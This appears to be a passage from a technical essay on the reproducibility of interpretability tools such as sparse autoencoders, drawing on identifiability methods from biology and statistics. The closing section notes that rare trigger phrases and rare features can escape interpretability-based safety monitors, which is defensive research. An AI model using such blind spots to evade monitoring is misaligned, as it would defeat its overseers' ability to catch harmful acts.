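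These experiments used a small model and little data. According to Zhang and Turner, Anthropic's tool for Claude Opus 4.6 explained only 61 per cent of the variance, yet 64 per cent of its claims about general themes and 24 per cent of its claims about details were plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. They recommend looking for recurring themes and confirming them by other means. For example, the tool's texts suggested that an early version of Claude mistook an English-speaking user for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated but the answers had not.

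Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests only whether a text identifies an activation, and a text can do so while describing it wrongly. Denamganaï's main experiment supports this. A language model read the texts and had to pick the true description of a conversation from a list. The texts helped a lot when the other descriptions came from different conversations, but when those were the true description with one or two claims changed, the texts closed only 12 per cent of the gap between uninformed and perfect choices for Qwen, and about 25 per cent for Gemma. Reading the conversation itself closed at least 92 per cent.

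One remedy is to add the missing constraint to training. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) rewarded true claims and penalised false ones for the last 50 training steps, which made the checkable claims much more accurate. When they did this throughout training, the texts became vague. The judge also can't directly check claims about the model's reasoning, because it can verify only claims that the input text confirms or refutes.

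Bazzani and Mossing trained each version of their tool with three seeds but compared only the scores. It is still unknown whether two runs would make the same claims about the same activation. Some scores, such as how well the texts revealed the period in which a book was written, fell during later training while reconstruction kept improving.

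## Testing which quantities are determined

A researcher can check whether an interpretation would still hold after another training run, even without knowing why runs differ. Most of the methods come from statistics and biology, and they work for any trained tool. The simplest is to repeat the training and measure how much the quantities behind the interpretation vary between runs.

### An ensemble of runs

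Suppose n runs differ only in their seed, and Q is a number that matters to the interpretation, such as the change in a logit when a feature is removed. The researcher then reports the mean of Q and its standard deviation across runs:

s = √( Σ (Qₖ − Q̄)² / (n − 1) )

For a direction, the average cosine between matched vectors from different runs serves the same purpose. The spread of the loss can't replace it, because Braun and colleagues' end-to-end SAEs had nearly the same loss in each run but quite different features.

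The method of matching features may matter little. Gerasimov and colleagues first allowed several features to match the same partner, then required one-to-one matches. The two sets of matched features had a Jaccard similarity of 0.978. The number of runs matters more. If a feature reappears in all of nine further runs, then at 95 per cent confidence its chance of failing to reappear could still be as high as 28 per cent. If it reappears in all of 95 further runs, that limit falls to 3 per cent.

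One can also build an ensemble from a single solution. Gutenkunst and colleagues take a random walk through parameter space that visits each parameter set with a probability proportional to exp(−C), where C is the cost. They then calculate the quantity they want to test for every set visited. In the growth-factor model, this gave a much narrower range for the activity of the enzyme Mek than the curvature at the best fit did. A measured activity of three quarters after eight minutes would have contradicted the ensemble but not the curvature estimate. Adam and colleagues sample a neural network's weights in a similar way. But a walk that starts from one solution will probably stay in its valley, whereas training from new seeds can reach others.

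### Fixing one quantity and retraining the rest

An ensemble shows where training happened to end, which may be a small part of the range that the loss allows. The *profile likelihood* explores that range systematically. Raue, Kreutz and colleagues (2009), in *Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models*, use it for models of cells. They fix one parameter θᵢ, re-optimise all the others, and record the lowest loss they can reach:

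L_profile(θᵢ) = min L(θ), over all θⱼ with j ≠ i

Then they repeat this for other values of θᵢ. If the profile is completely flat, the parameter is unidentifiable. If it rises but levels off below a chosen threshold on one side, the data do not limit the parameter on that side. If it crosses the threshold on both sides, the crossing points are the ends of a confidence interval. For a 95 per cent interval with normally distributed errors, the threshold is a rise of 3.84 in the sum of squared residuals.

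The earlier pair of SAE features with E[z²] = 1 and E[z₁z₂] = 0.99 shows why the retraining matters. Under reconstruction loss, moving d₁ by a distance s raises the loss by ½s² if everything else stays fixed. If d₂ can adjust, it moves 0.99 times as far in the opposite direction, which cancels most of the change, and the loss rises by only ½(1 − 0.99²)s².

| Distance d₁ moves | Rise in loss, d₂ fixed | Rise in loss, d₂ retrained |
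|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| 0.7 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |

With a tolerance of 0.005, d₁ can move by 0.71 if d₂ is free to adjust, but by only 0.1 if d₂ is held fixed. Suppose d₁ has length 1 and two runs displace it sideways by 0.71 in opposite directions. The cosine similarity between the two resulting vectors is then 0.33, whereas with d₂ fixed it would be at least 0.98.

In that example the curvature of the full loss would also have given the right answer, because the loss is quadratic in the decoder vectors, but in other cases only the profile does. For example, suppose an enzyme's rate is kx/(K + x), and it is measured as 1.00 at x = 1 and 1.83 at x = 2, each with an error of 0.1. The best fit is k = 11 and K = 10. Fixing K at 1 and refitting k raises the sum of squared residuals, in units of the error variance, by 9.0. Fixing K at 100 raises it by only 0.44, and even an infinite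 K raises it by 0.56. The 95 per cent interval for K therefore runs from 1.9 to infinity. The curvature at the best fit gives an interval from about −19 to 39, which includes impossible negative values and excludes large values that fit the data.

Raue and colleagues applied the method to a signalling pathway in which the protein STAT enters the cell nucleus. Four of the model's seven parameters had flat profiles. The experiment had measured the protein only in arbitrary units, so a tenfold higher starting concentration fits equally well if three other parameters are a tenth as large. Tracking how the other parameters change along a profile reveals such trade-offs. The places where the model's predictions change most along the profile are good places to take a new measurement. For an interpretability tool, those places would be the inputs on which the retrained versions disagree most.

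Retraining a large tool many times takes a lot of compute, though each retraining can start from the previous solution. Repeated retraining is feasible for small networks. *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations* (2025) studies models that combine known equations with a neural network, and re-optimises the network's weights at each fixed value of a parameter.

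### Curvature without the full matrix

A tool with 25 million parameters has a Hessian with 625 trillion entries, but most calculations only require its product with a vector. For the output metric G, one can compute the product Gv in three steps:

1. Shift the activation by a small multiple η of v and divide the change in the logits by η. The result is approximately u = Jv.
2. Multiply by the Fisher matrix of the output, which turns each entry uₜ into pₜ(uₜ − ū), where ū is the average of u weighted by the probabilities p.
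3. Multiply by Jᵀ, which is an ordinary backward pass.

Replacing the activation with the tool's parameters gives products with the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian. Standard algorithms can find the largest eigenvalues from a modest number of these products. Wang and colleagues did this for G in two 8-billion-parameter models, using about 1,000 likely tokens and keeping 50 directions. In early and middle layers, the effective rank was below about 8, or 0.2 per cent of the 4,096 dimensions. This approximation covers only the stiff end of the spectrum, so it cannot show whether the remaining directions are nearly flat or exactly flat.

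A small sample of inputs can also make directions look flat. *ViViT* (2021) computes the exact Gauss–Newton spectrum from a smaller matrix with one row for each combination of input and output, so there are at most as many nonzero eigenvalues as rows. With 100 inputs and 1,000 output tokens, at least 24.9 million of the 25 million directions would have no curvature for any tool. The spectrum is informative only where it stays the same as the number of inputs grows.

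For a single quantity Q, one doesn't need the spectrum. If g is the gradient of Q with respect to the parameters and ε is the tolerated rise in loss, Q can change by at most

√(2ε gᵀH⁻¹g)

in the quadratic approximation. A quantity is well determined if its gradient has little weight on sloppy directions. One can find H⁻¹g by solving Hy = g iteratively, again using only products. This is slow for a sloppy H. Adding a constant to the eigenvalues speeds it up, but makes Q look better determined than it is.

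### Interpolating between two runs

To find out whether two runs ended in the same valley, one can use the interpolation test suggested earlier for end-to-end SAEs. It measures the loss at mixtures of the two runs' matched parameters:

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B, for t from 0 to 1

A rise in loss along this straight path can mislead, as it does for the earlier SAE with one feature. Half its activations are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1), and each of the two runs has learned a different one of these directions. The table gives the loss, ½‖x − x̂‖² plus any penalty, at the ends and halfway. The curved path rotates the encoder and decoder vectors together and keeps their length at 1.

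| Penalty on z | Either end | Halfway, straight path | Halfway, curved path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.313 | 0.250 |
| 0.1 | 0.298 | 0.380 | 0.316 |

Without a penalty, the two solutions lie in one perfectly flat valley, but the loss still rises along the straight path between them because averaging shortens the vectors. Adding the penalty separates the minima, and the barrier along the straight path is then more than four times as high as the lowest barrier between them.

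Whole networks show similar behaviour. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) reports that the midpoint of a straight path between two networks often has a very high loss. Loss usually stays low along a straight path only if the networks shared their early training or one network's neurons are reordered to match the other's. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) searches for curved paths between networks trained from different seeds, without reordering neurons. A researcher who finds a barrier between two SAEs should therefore also search for a curved path, for example by retraining from the midpoint with some decoder vectors fixed at their midpoint values. Poor matching can also create a barrier. If only 30 per cent of features have a partner, as Paulo and Belrose found on Llama, the pairing of the rest is close to arbitrary.

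### Random directions and random networks

A tool's score means little unless we know what a tool with arbitrary parts would score. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed an SAE's decoder vectors at random values and trained everything else, which amounts to one point on a profile for the whole decoder. In a second control, they fixed the encoder vectors instead. In a third, they trained the decoder vectors but kept each one's cosine with its random starting value at 0.8 or above.

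The controls did almost as well as fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90 for automatic descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits. These scores therefore can't show that the learned directions are special. Reconstruction loss separates the two groups better. The controls explained 79 per cent of the variance and the trained SAEs 85 per cent, so the controls left 40 per cent more unexplained.

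Another control keeps the tool and randomises the language model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In the larger models, the features' descriptions scored about as well as those for the trained model. The entropy of each feature's activation across tokens did distinguish the two. This is −Σ qₜ ln qₜ, where qₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. It is zero for a feature that responds to a single token and 2.3 for one that responds equally to ten. The entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in the random ones. The random networks' features were easy to describe because they mostly picked out individual tokens.

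Random directions are also a useful comparison for a profile. Picozzi moved the subspace that four Pythia models use to produce their predictions and re-optimised the other parameters. The loss rose in proportion to the square of the distance moved, so the data determine the subspace. But it rose only 1.14 to 1.27 times as fast as in matched random controls, so most of the rise was not specific to the directions tested.

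### Replacing a poorly determined quantity

Sometimes a better-determined quantity can answer the same question. For a decoder direction d, the obvious candidate is its effect on the logits, Jd. In the three-axis example, suppose that J = diag(1, 0.1, 0.01) and that F is the identity matrix, which gives the same G as before. The tolerance let d move by 0.1, 1 and 10 along the three axes, but Jd moves by only 0.1 in each case. To compare two runs, one can use the cosine weighted by the output metric,

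dᵀGd′ / √(dᵀGd · d′ᵀGd′)

averaged over the inputs on which both features are on. High agreement is what one would expect after training on output loss, so it supports claims about what a feature does to the output, but not about how the model computes that output.

For a group of features that vary together, one can report the subspace they span, as with the unstable SAE features that shared a subspace across seeds. If the columns of V and V′ are k perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspaces from two runs, the overlap is ‖VᵀV′‖²/k, where the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. Two random k-dimensional subspaces of an n-dimensional space have an average overlap of k/n. For 10 dimensions out of 768, that average is about 0.013, so an overlap of 0.6 is far above chance.

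The set of inputs on which a feature fires can substitute for its encoder direction, although even these sets differed between runs of the end-to-end SAEs.

The same idea applies to comparisons between language models. Picozzi calculated the distances between many contexts in ten models, first from their activations, which depend on the models' internal coordinates, and then from their next-token probabilities, which do not. The rank correlation between models averaged 0.62 for distances from middle-layer activations and 0.88 for distances from the probabilities.

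### Filters and patterns

The encoder–decoder distinction arises when brain researchers train a classifier on many measurement channels. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, call the classifier's weights a *filter*, because they extract a signal from the data. A *pattern* shows how strongly the signal appears in each channel. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs the pattern and could remove the wrong tissue if they relied on the filter.

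Suppose channel 1 records a signal s plus a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and channel 2 records only d:

x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d

The filter w = (1, −1) recovers s exactly, since x₁ − x₂ = s. Channel 2 has as large a weight as channel 1, although it contains no signal. Haufe and colleagues show how to convert a filter into its pattern:

a = Σₓw / var(w · x)

Here Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the channels. If s has variance 1, d has variance 4 and the two are independent, Σₓ has rows (5, 4) and (4, 4). Then Σₓw = (1, 0), the variance of w · x is 1, and the pattern is (1, 0), which correctly shows that only channel 1 contains the signal. For several filters, the formula becomes A = ΣₓWΣ_ŝ⁻¹, where Σ_ŝ is the covariance matrix of the extracted signals.

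A classifier can even give more weight to a channel that is almost uncorrelated with the class than to an informative one. In another of their examples, channel 1 has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and channel 2 only 0.04. The best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1, because this cancels noise that the channels share. Its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class.

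The conversion also removes some of the sloppiness in an encoder vector. Suppose two uncorrelated axes have variances of 1 and 0.0001, and two training runs produce the encoder vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5). Their cosine similarity is only 0.20, but they respond almost identically to real activations. Multiplying by Σₓ gives (1, 0) and (1, 0.0005), which point in almost the same direction. For an SAE feature, whose strength z is not linear in x, one can compute cov(x, z)/var(z) directly. This direction could be more reproducible than an end-to-end SAE's decoder vector, provided the feature fires on the same inputs in each run.

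A pattern is limited evidence, because even a filter that extracts a meaningless mixture has a well-defined pattern. A pattern also includes anything that tends to occur with the signal, and it describes the activations, not what later layers do with them.

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, address these problems in image networks by learning filters and patterns together. (They call the pattern the "encoding direction" because it writes the concept into the activation, which reverses the usual SAE terms.) They estimate each pattern with the covariance formula, using only image patches that contain the concept, to reduce the influence of concepts that exclude one another. A penalty keeps each filter at right angles to the other concepts' patterns. To link the directions to what the network uses, another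 loss term moves activations to the point where every concept detector is at its decision threshold, and trains the directions so that the network's own prediction is also uncertain there. The method recovered the true pairs in artificial data, but this check isn't possible in real networks, where the true pairs are unknown.

### How much loss to tolerate

All these tests depend on how much extra loss counts as negligible. In biology, measurement error suggests a threshold, but even there, *Practical unidentifiability of a simple vector-borne disease model* notes that a profile's shallowness is a matter of degree. A language model's outputs have no measurement error to suggest a threshold, so the researcher has to choose one.

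Vaintrob (2025) argues in *Dmitry's Koan* that one can interpret a network only at a stated level of precision. Counts of three- or four-word sequences account for most of the difference in loss between an untrained network and a large language model, but nobody would call them an explanation of the model. An explanation at the highest precision would have to include every accident of training. Vaintrob suggests the gap in loss between the model under study and a much better one as a natural scale for precision. He also proposes sampling random weights near the trained ones until the loss has risen by a chosen amount, then checking whether a finding still holds.

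Bushnaq and colleagues suggested the difference in loss between seeds as a scale for networks, and it is a sensible minimum for a tool too. Reporting results at several tolerances is better still. In a quadratic valley, a tolerance a hundred times smaller narrows the range of a quantity by a factor of ten. If the range does not narrow at all, the direction is exactly flat.

### Inputs that the training text rarely contains

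The loss is an average over some set of inputs, and a direction that is flat on those inputs may not be flat on others. Similarly, Srinivas argues in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals* that two networks can agree on infinitely many inputs and still have very different gradients. He recommends training models to be smoother. A reader replied that the real difficulty is models that agree on nearly all inputs of interest and differ elsewhere.

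For safety, rare inputs may matter most. If a kind of input makes up a fraction ρ of the data, a tolerance of ε on the average loss allows the loss on that kind to rise by as much as ε/ρ. With a tolerance of 0.005, the KL divergence could rise by 5 on one token in a thousand, which is enough for the tool to give a nearly certain token a probability below 1 per cent. For a trigger phrase that occurs once in a million tokens, the tolerance sets practically no limit. Vaintrob would ignore behaviour that helps with only a few dozen passages, which is reasonable for a general account of a model but not for a monitor that has to catch a rare harmful act.

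One remedy is to set a separate tolerance for each kind of input, including rare kinds that researchers write or collect, and compute the ensemble and the profile on each. This serves the same purpose as running a new kind of experiment on a cell. Disagreement between the tools in an ensemble can also flag unfamiliar inputs for a person to examine.

Agreement between runs is only partly reassuring, because they may all have missed the same thing. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some of them thousands of times as common as others. They trained four types of SAE, and each explained 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, but the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them common. Several such SAEs could agree closely about the common features and all miss a rare one that a monitor needs. Researchers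 can test for this by planting a rare feature in the activations and checking how often the tool finds it.
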